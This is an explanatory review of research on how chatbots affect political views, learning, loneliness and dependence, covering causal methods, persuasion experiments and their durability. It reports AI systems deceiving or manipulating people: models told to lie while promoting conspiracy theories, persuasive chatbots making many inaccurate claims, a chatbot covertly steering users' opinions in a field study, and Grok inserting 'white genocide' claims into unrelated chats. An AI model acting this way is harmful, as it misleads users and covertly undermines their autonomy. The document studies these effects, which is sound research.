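# Measuring how conversational AI affects opinions, learning, wellbeing and dependence

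## What these studies measure and how they establish cause

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. People use them to draft letters, explain homework or find recipes, and less often for company. Researchers in psychology, political science, economics and education are studying whether these conversations affect what people believe about politics, what they can do without help, how lonely or content they feel, and how attached they become to the chatbot.

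The population in question is very large. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite over 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* gives a figure of more than 1 billion. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes Adam Fry of OpenAI putting it at 1.2 billion in November, up from 1 billion two months before.

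Most of what these people type is practical. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classification of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance made up 28.8%, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9%, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Contractor and Reyes add that people of college age send nearly half of all messages, and that more than a quarter of those concern learning. These percentages don't measure how many people use AI for each purpose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most of them used general-purpose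 assistants, and only a few used companion chatbots, which firms design for friendship or romance.

### The comparison nobody can observe

Suppose someone claims that a month of using a chatbot made Anna lonelier. That person is comparing how lonely Anna is after the month with how lonely she would have been after the same month without the chatbot. Researchers can observe only the first. They call the second the counterfactual, and every method in this field is a way to find a substitute for it.

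Anna's loneliness before the month is a poor guide to how lonely she would have been without the chatbot, because exams end, winter sets in and people who feel unusually low tend to recover anyway. Her neighbour who never uses a chatbot may be an even worse comparison. In an invented town of 100 people, loneliness is scored from 20 to 80. Without chatbots, 50 lonely residents would score 50 and 50 sociable residents would score 30. Using a chatbot helps a little, lowering anyone's score by 2 points. Lonely people are keener to use one, so 40 of them do, compared with only 10 of the sociable residents.

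| Who decides on use | Users' average | Non-users' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents choose (40 lonely and 10 sociable users) | 44 | 34 | +10 |
| A lottery chooses (25 lonely and 25 sociable users) | 38 | 40 | −2 |

A survey of the town as residents themselves arranged it would find users 10 points lonelier than non-users, and a careless reader would conclude that the chatbot does harm. The 10 points are the sum of a true effect of −2 and a difference of 12 that existed beforehand, which researchers call selection. In the usual notation, Y(1) is a person's score with the chatbot, Y(0) the score without it, and E the average over a group:

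E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

The left side is what a survey can measure. The first term on the right is the effect on users, and the bracket is selection. Surveying a million people instead of a hundred doesn't shrink the bracket. Statistical adjustment can, and in the invented town, where people differ only in loneliness, adjusting for earlier loneliness would remove it. People in a real town differ in many other ways, and nobody has a complete list of what to adjust for.

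Assigning people by lottery requires no such list. On average, it balances the two groups on loneliness and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. The term in brackets is therefore zero on average, and researchers can use the non-users' outcomes to estimate how the users would have fared without the AI. A single lottery can still produce uneven groups, with 28 lonely people in one and 22 in the other. The resulting error shrinks as the groups grow, and researchers can calculate its likely size.

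### The main designs

Survey experiments are the cheapest way to run a randomized study. Researchers usually pay people to hold one conversation, randomly assign what the chatbot will try to do in it, and compare opinions afterwards. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) includes a survey experiment at the end of a longer study. A chatbot openly argued against participants' views of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, while a control group chatted about their impressions of autumn. This design measures how persuasive a conversation is once it is under way, but not how often people would start one without being paid. It also can't show whether the change lasts unless researchers follow up weeks later. Velez and colleagues point out that it may even underestimate the effect of a real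 chatbot, because participants use an unfamiliar program and use it only once.

Laboratory trials have the same strength and a similar limitation. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and randomly chose which rooms could use AI. Fixing the time let them isolate how much a student learns from a given period of study, but it also meant they couldn't test whether a student with a chatbot at home would have spent the 35 minutes studying at all.

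A field experiment randomly assigns people to conditions in their ordinary setting. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform, gave participants four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions for eight weeks. One version was instructed to argue subtly against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Forty percent of the people with that version never encountered the subject, which a survey experiment could not have revealed. Participants were paid for holding at least ten conversations a week, so their use was not entirely ordinary.

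The conclusions a field experiment can support depend on what its comparison group does. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, and randomised whether they typed or spoke, how expressive the voice was, and what they talked about. This is a sound basis for comparing voice with text. Loneliness fell slightly across the sample, but everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show that chatbots caused the fall. Fang and colleagues concede that holidays or the season could account for it. Participants who talked longer ended up lonelier, but they chose how long to talk, so the link may reflect differences between people rather than an effect of use. Kirk and colleagues also compared chatbots with one another in their month-long trial, using versions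 of one model that they had tuned to range from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. A separate group had a single conversation at the start of the month.

People who have never used AI are becoming scarce, which makes it harder to study the effects of starting. Deactivation studies instead measure what happens when users stop. Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each ChatGPT account for messages from other devices. This design estimates how established users would fare over two weeks without AI assistants. It cannot cover people who would refuse to stop for $40 a week, because participants had to be willing to accept that payment. The effects of stopping also may not be the reverse of the effects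 of starting. For example, someone who has spent two years asking a chatbot instead of colleagues may not be able to rebuild those working relationships in two weeks.

In a panel study, researchers question the same people repeatedly, without assigning them to use or avoid a chatbot, and look at what comes before what. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, analysed two rounds of answers from 439 users of companion chatbots, relating use in the first round to use and wellbeing in the second. This improves on a single survey, because wellbeing in the second round cannot have caused use in the first. But something the questionnaire leaves out could still affect both. A divorce shortly before the first round, for example, could lead someone to use a companion chatbot and also lower their wellbeing for months. Small decisions in the analysis can also change the results.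 By the second round, 108 of the 439 had quit, and the researchers counted their use as zero. When they left these people out, a direct link between intensity of use and wellbeing was statistically significant, which it had not been in the full sample. The indirect links that they stress in their title held either way.

A quasi-experiment uses an event that partly determines who is exposed to something and when. For example, ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made it available to every student at once, at a time none of them chose. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes work by Rismanchian and colleagues on 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After the release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily do for them. Their retention scores fell on supervised tests, while scores on unsupervised tests rose. A before-and-after comparison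 like this can detect a change across a whole population, in its normal setting, over years, but it cannot by itself separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other changes in the same period. Researchers therefore look for a comparison that the event should not have affected, such as problems that chatbots solve badly.

Log analysis has the greatest scale but provides the weakest evidence about cause. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran some 36 million automated classifications on over 3 million conversations. A language model checked for cues such as signs of loneliness or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name, and no human read the text. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, which researchers could hardly have learned from a trial with a thousand volunteers. Logs don't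 record the rest of a person's life, so Phang and colleagues linked theirs to a survey with 4,076 responses and ran the trial by Fang and colleagues in parallel. Fan similarly complains that the large datasets on learning contain the task and the finished work but nothing on whether the user could now do the task alone.

Even when logs are used only to describe how people use AI, they can mislead if the sampled conversations are unrepresentative. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found a mix of topics close to OpenAI's worldwide figures. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), practical guidance made up 14.7% of conversations, compared with 28.8% worldwide, and self-expression made up 16.7%. The Australian conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of logs that people agreed to share, which may differ from the whole user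 base for reasons unrelated to Australia.

### How researchers score the outcomes

Political opinion is the simplest outcome to measure. Velez and colleagues averaged answers to three items on a five-point scale: whether the government should provide a universal basic income (UBI), whether the participant supports a UBI of $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on. The chatbot argued for UBI with opponents and against it with supporters, so the researchers flipped signs where needed to make a positive number always mean movement towards the chatbot's side.

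Studies of learning need an unassisted test, because a student who hands in a better essay with a chatbot's help may have learned nothing. Fan defines learning as K₁ − K₀, where K₀ and K₁ are unassisted ability before and after a period of use, whatever the quality of the work in between. Contractor and Reyes gave students five multiple-choice questions straight after the study session and ten more about a week later, with no notes, internet or AI. Students also wrote a second essay under the same rules, with prompts such as "analyze the three main barriers to scaling carbon capture technologies". Graders who did not know which group a student belonged to scored the essays from 0 to 10, and a language model scored them too.

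Researchers measure loneliness by asking people about their feelings, usually with some version of the UCLA (University of California, Los Angeles) Loneliness Scale. In the full version, described in *Investigating the relationships of different social media platform use with life satisfaction*, people rate twenty statements from 1 (never) to 4 (often), for a total between 20 and 80. Half are negative ("I feel isolated from others") and half are positive ("There are people I can talk to"), with the positive ones scored in reverse. An eight-item version, whose wording appears in *The neurocognitive impact of loneliness and social networks on social adaptation*, includes "People are around me but not with me". Fang and colleagues also used eight items and reported the result on a scale from 1 to 4; their participants began at 2.22. A three-item version for large surveys ("How often do you feel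 that you lack companionship?") has a correlation of 0.82 with the twenty-item scale, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Stress Scale (PSS-10) in Ecuadorian adults*. Feeling lonely is different from being alone, and Fang and colleagues measured contact with family and friends separately.

Wellbeing is broader than loneliness, and a common measure of it is the Five Well-Being Index, or WHO-5 (WHO, 2024). It has five positive statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed", which people rate from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Multiplying the sum by 4 gives a score from 0 to 100. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being* puts the threshold for a clinically relevant change at 10 points. Loneliness and wellbeing need not change together. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI lowered loneliness but made no detectable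 difference to general wellbeing. Researchers measure emotional dependence with other scales, which include questions about distress at losing the chatbot or a felt need for it.

### Reading the size of an effect

With scales running from 1 to 4, 20 to 80 and 0 to 100, raw points are hard to compare. Researchers therefore divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary between people. Velez and colleagues report the same two results in several units, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

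| Unit | Eight weeks of quiet argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points supporting $1,500 a month | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.36 SD moves a person from the middle of the control group to about the 64th percentile, and a gain of 0.034 SD to about the 51st. The percentage points come from treating the $1,500 item as a ballot in which only "support" counts as a yes. They are easier to picture, but they depend on how many people started near the threshold for answering "support".

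If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true effect. The interval for eight weeks of quiet argument reaches down to zero, so the argument may have had no effect. The upper end is more important here. It is 0.07 SD, far below any effect compatible with the results for the single open conversation. Because the interval is so narrow, finding little effect is informative. A small study with an interval from −0.3 to 0.4 SD would also have found no clear effect, but it would have ruled out very little.

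Comparing effects in SDs can also mislead. Straight after the study session, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%, which Contractor and Reyes convert to 0.28 SD. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. The lead shrank by nearly half in percentage points but only a quarter in SDs because scores on the later, ten-question test were closer together, so each percentage point equalled a larger fraction of an SD.

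Whether an effect of 0.28 SD is large depends on what it is compared with. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education in which the median effect was 0.10 SD. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for loneliness was also about 0.10 SD. On the eight-item scale, given the spread of scores that Fang and colleagues observed, an effect of 0.10 SD would be equivalent to roughly six in ten people changing one of their eight answers by one step.

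A lottery determines what researchers offer people, but people choose whether to use it. About 70% of the students with permission to use AI did so, and comparing those students with everyone else would reintroduce selection. The intention-to-treat effect compares the groups as the lottery assigned them, including people who ignored the offer. Both the 7.2 points and the 0.034 SD are intention-to-treat effects. In the invented town, if only 30 of the 50 lottery winners opened the chatbot, and lonely people were no more likely to do so than sociable people, the intention-to-treat effect would be −1.2 points instead of −2. This effect is the useful one for a college deciding whether to permit AI, since the college cannot make students use it. Researchers who want the effect of use itself can estimate the complier average causal effect, which is the effect on people who used AI because they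 were allowed to. In the student trial, it was 10.4 points.

Researchers also have to decide which results to report. A team that measures twenty unrelated outcomes, none of which the chatbot affects, should expect one of them to look significant at the usual 5% level by luck. The main defence is preregistration, in which researchers file a dated public plan naming their outcomes and analyses before they see the data. Departures from the plan are common and do little harm if readers can see them. Zhao and colleagues had planned to compare only the start and end of their study, but switched to a model that also used every survey in between and added demographic controls. They list both changes and report that the estimates were similar without them. Velez and colleagues preregistered their experiment but say they thought of the hypothetical ballot afterwards, so the results of 1 and 21 percentage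 points deserve a little less trust than those in SDs.

### Where researchers disagree

Velez and colleagues found that one conversation with a chatbot shifted people's opinions by half a point on a five-point scale. Some researchers take results like this to mean that such a conversation can change a person substantially. Velez and colleagues conclude that ordinary use leaves opinions roughly unchanged, because people seldom have such conversations unless they are paid to.

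Chatbots may also do harm gradually, over months, by replacing effort and human company, largely regardless of what they say. A student may use one instead of struggling through a draft, or an office worker may ask it instead of a colleague. Zhao and colleagues interpret their deactivation results this way.

Others think it is too broad to ask what chatbots do to people, because the effects depend on how a firm designs the chatbot and how a person uses it. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who used AI as a tutor kept their gains a week later, while the gains of students who had it write for them faded. But the students chose how to use it, so part of that difference may come from existing differences between the two groups.

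## The case that a conversation with AI changes political views

The claim that talking to AI can change someone's political views rests on survey experiments with paid participants. In each of four recent sets of experiments, which together collected about 133,000 responses, opinions moved on average towards the side the chatbot argued for.

### How an assigned conversation works

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of the four sets in Britain and published it in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys.

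A lottery gave each participant a position on some current political issue. The participant rated their agreement with three statements of it from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Another lottery decided whether they would talk to a chatbot with instructions to win them over, or join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. People could leave the chat after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which took about nine minutes. Then they rated the same statements again. The effect is a simple difference:

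effect = average final rating after a persuasive chat − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuaded group finishes at 62 and the control group at 53. The effect is 9 points rather than 12 because the control group also rose by 3, perhaps from thinking about the question twice. The first rating is still useful because most of the variation in final answers reflects where people began, and adjusting for that lets researchers detect an effect of one or two points.

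The shifts are measured in points on the agreement scale. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. It doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides.

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if participants in both finish. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, at slightly different rates across conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and the main results held. Later experiments had the control group chat with an AI about a non-political topic, so that both groups spent time using one. Participants could still guess what the researchers hoped to see, a problem common to most studies of chatbots.

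### Conspiracy beliefs

The design became well known through work on conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought that these beliefs meet psychological needs and so withstand evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because the evidence was too weak and generic. A believer usually has particular reasons, and a chatbot can respond to whichever ones the person brings up, while a pamphlet can't answer them all.

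Researchers tested whether talking to a chatbot reduces belief in conspiracy theories among 2,190 Americans. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that belief fell by 20% on average, that the reduction lasted at least two months, and that fact-checkers rated 99% of a sample of the chatbot's arguments as true. A 20% fall would move someone from 80 out of 100 to 64, leaving them doubtful about the theory but not disbelieving it.

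Later experiments applied the method to more political beliefs and tested which parts of it matter. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. A chatbot that answered each person's own claim lowered their confidence in it more than an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong did. Adapting the argument to the person's values made no significant difference. Confidence fell most among the participants who had been most convinced. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* reports an experiment in which researchers randomly described the same AI to 955 people as either an AI tool or a human expert. The AI lowered belief under both labels, so the effect doesn't depend on people thinking of a machine as neutral. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built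 chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes newer work by researchers at Cornell, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, in which chatbots countered conspiracy theories that were still emerging.

All these chatbots were arguing people out of a belief, which may be easier than arguing them into one. Any long, well-informed conversation might make a person less sure of their views, but a campaign has to strengthen people's views. If chatbots could only weaken beliefs, the case would be much narrower than it looks.

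In four experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The model was told to argue either for or against the theory and was allowed to lie. It raised belief substantially when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief when it argued against it. Participants rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and came away trusting AI more.

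Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguing for one, and a later correction undid the effect of arguing for one. When participants wrote mock social media posts afterwards, debunking improved the posts considerably, while promotion had little effect on them. Developers' choices also mattered. A simple instruction to say only accurate things made the models far worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to do so. Still, the experiments show that a chatbot can strengthen a belief, at least in someone who is undecided.

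### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Conspiracy theories are usually false, so the facts favour the person arguing against them. On most political questions, the facts don't favour one side so clearly. Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments covered 707 positions across the political spectrum and used 19 models, the newest from early 2025. The researchers measured whether the models could persuade people, and also tested changes a campaign might make to increase the effect. Before any of these changes improved persuasion, typical effects were between 7 and 10 points.

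| What the researchers changed | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 |
| Selecting the most promising reply at each turn, in openly available models | +2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Selecting the most promising reply, in companies' own leading models | +0.63 |
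| Giving the model personal information about the participant | +0.43 |
| Training the model to imitate successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |

The top row compares two releases of GPT-4o that were about the same size but differed in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI was presumably not trying to make GPT-4o better at politics, yet the update increased its persuasive effect by more than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

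Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This made Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money and no access to a leading company's model could therefore have a persuasive chatbot.

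Giving the models personal information made them less than half a point more persuasive, a much smaller gain than public worry about targeted propaganda would suggest. The models received people's starting opinions and their reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender, education and party.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from tailoring messages, and little from conversation. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with 3,681 Americans, on immigration and on how much of their own views teachers should bring into school. GPT-4 sent some people a generic message and others a message tailored to their background. It held a six-turn conversation with the rest, either arguing directly or interviewing them so that they would find their own reasons to change. Opinions shifted by about 2.5 to 4 points. The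 conversations were no more persuasive than the generic message, and the interviews were often the least persuasive.

In the British experiments, by contrast, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they should have detected a gap that large. But the British gaps amounted to a 41% to 52% increase over the message alone. The same increase over a message that moves people by 3 points would be only 1.2 to 1.6 points, near the limit of what they could detect. The two results are compatible if conversation multiplies the effect the arguments already have, in which case a chatbot with weak arguments would gain little from conversation.

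Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades mainly through the amount of information it gives. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in over 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, persuaded people less than telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible.

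The models often gave wrong information. Across all models, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those initially opposed by 26.1 points, but 30% of the claims they made were inaccurate.

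When the researchers explicitly told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive, which suggests that false claims are not what persuades people. The false claims seem to be a by-product of a model producing as many claims as it can.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that information alone explains why chatbots persuade. They gave the same instruction to seven models, some of them newer. It made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points on their measure. In their analysis of 4,790 conversations, how far people moved was unrelated to prominent use of sources and numbers, but strongly related to being urged to do something concrete, such as calling a state representative.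 This second correlation may run in the other direction, since a chatbot has more reason to suggest a phone call to someone who is already coming round. The instruction was randomly assigned, however, so the GPT-5 result is stronger evidence.

### Against advertisements, debaters and canvassers

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) assigned voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. How worrying a shift of that size is depends partly on how it compares with the effects of other forms of persuasion. The American effect was larger than researchers usually find for a campaign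 advertisement, but as Chen and colleagues point out, the figures for advertisements came from earlier experiments with different participants.

Chen and colleagues directly compared chatbots with political video advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. In the first, they randomly assigned people to an unrelated video, a political advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or a chatbot. The advertisement raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the advertisement blank, so the researchers estimated its effect by reweighting results from an earlier study to match the new sample. They estimated an effect of 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

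These figures count people who cross into support, so they can be compared with the 21 percentage points that Velez and colleagues found for one open conversation about a basic income, but not with points on an agreement scale. The chats were also longer than the video advertisements. A typical chat had seven exchanges and over 600 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted less than a minute. The experiment shows that a chat someone finishes wins more support than an advertisement someone watches, but it doesn't show which one a campaign should buy.

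Human persuaders in conversation are a closer match. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models against several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants didn't learn whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the experiments on policy opinions, AI moved participants' views by about 13 points.

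| Human persuaders | Their average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers let the debaters, who included four world champions, vote on which issues to argue, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, the debaters spent eight more hours with a tool that showed them which of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have said at any moment. Afterwards they used more facts per conversation, but their 1-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 humans did better than the average AI once the analysis allowed for luck.

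Much of the AI's lead over the coached debaters came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to an average of 55 words and 92 seconds per message, its lead fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

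This is better evidence for the role of information than the correlations in the earlier British work, because the researchers changed the AI's output themselves. But they changed length, delay and number of claims together, so a long, instant reply might also have persuaded people by looking authoritative or by leaving them no time to think of an objection. Participants also could not tell true claims from false ones, since the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the partner had made things up.

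The setting caused some of the human persuaders' disadvantage. They couldn't paste in text or start typing before the other person had finished, whereas a real campaign worker could keep paragraphs ready. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or family doctor might do better. The results apply to typed conversation, where a fast writer has the largest advantage.

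### From opinions to actions

People can report a new opinion on a survey without giving anything up, so researchers have also looked for effects on behaviour. In the last of the experiments comparing AI with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control group that had a non-political chat, people gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

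*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. Across 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

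These effects are large, but they may not be evidence that people changed their minds. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. The chatbot persuaded some people and prompted others to act on views they already held. Of eight strategies, supplying information about the issue changed opinions the most and increased signatures the least, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model choose freely among all the tactics raised signing by 23.7 points.

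Hackenburg and colleagues go further and report no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinion and its effect on signing. They warn that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is sensible, but the missing correlation is weak support for it. They compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, and the effects on signing in the second were all fairly similar, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

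### How much of the change lasts

Many of these experiments end within minutes of the conversation. Chen and colleagues, for instance, measured opinions only once afterwards. A campaign would need the change to last until election day.

In the first large follow-up, the 20% reduction in conspiracy belief found by Costello, Pennycook and Rand was still there after two months. Changes in policy opinions seem to fade sooner. In the British experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month.

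The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. Of roughly 4,055 people who had discussed policy, 2,782 answered, or about 69%. Among those who returned, the results were:

| Persuader | Effect straight after (points) | Effect months later (points, 95% interval) |
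|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, while the human canvassers' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points was statistically significant. When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

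The 31% who did not return for the follow-up could bias the results if they differ from those who did. People were equally likely to return whether they had talked to an AI or a human, and the AI's lead remained after several corrections for dropout. The size of the lasting effect is less certain. If the conversation had no lasting effect on people who didn't return, the average over everyone would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9. The follow-up was also not part of the preregistered plan.

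The small effect that remained is evidence against the sceptical explanation that participants merely gave the answer the researchers seemed to want, since they would have had little reason to give it again ten months later. The researchers were also surprised that the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' did. Psychologists expect opinions formed without much thought to fade quickly, and an AI that instantly produces many claims leaves people little room for thought.

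It is unclear why changes in conspiracy beliefs would last longer than changes in policy opinions. One possibility is that conspiracy theories depend on facts that stay the same, while someone who has just changed their mind about immigration keeps hearing opposing arguments. The studies also used different participants, models and measures, which may partly explain the contrast.

An effect of 1.9 points from 15 minutes of typing is small but not zero, and a chatbot can repeat the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repetition to future work, because a second and third conversation might add to the first or only restore what had faded.

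## The case that chatbots change few views in ordinary use

Psychologists noticed long before chatbots that persuasion works better in experiments than outside them. In a 1959 paper, the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland noted that experimenters often changed people's attitudes with a single message, while surveys of the public found much less change. He argued that much of the difference comes from who hears the message. An experimenter has a captive audience, whereas people at home mostly choose what to listen to, and often choose what they already agree with. Velez and colleagues cite Hovland's paper as an early example of the problem they think affects research on chatbots.

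### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, by encountering it and paying attention, and can then accept or reject it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied the two steps to chatbots. As a rough formula:

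average effect on a population = share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

A survey experiment pays people to chat, so nearly everyone assigned to talk to the chatbot does. Outside the experiment, if a chatbot shifts the views of the people who talk to it by 10 points, but only one voter in a hundred does, the average shift across all voters is 0.1 points.

Chen and colleagues estimated both how much a chatbot changes opinions and how many people will talk to one. In an experiment with 5,198 people in December 2024, some participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others watched a three-minute video of a teacher. The chatbot and the video each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta to find out how many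 people would talk to such a chatbot outside a survey. Of 8,253 people who saw an offer of $1 for having a conversation, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If those 73 also had a lasting change of 5 points, the average change among everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 points.

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video advertisement. The chatbot looks cheaper only because they assumed that it would keep 100% of the effect it had in a survey, while the video would keep 1% when it ran as a YouTube advertisement. That 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they asked, and the median was 14%. With the median answer, video costs about $7 per persuaded voter, and even a chatbot three times as persuasive as the one they tested would be more expensive. Newer models beat advertisements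 in surveys, but that improves only the second term of the formula.

These costs apply to a campaign that has to attract people to its chatbot. A company with a popular chatbot already has users, and could try to influence them while they ask about other things.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve with a subtler approach. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled on their chatbot platform. Participants who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences to the platform. Over four weeks of paid tasks, such as planning trips, average trust in the platform rose from 3.27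 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups.

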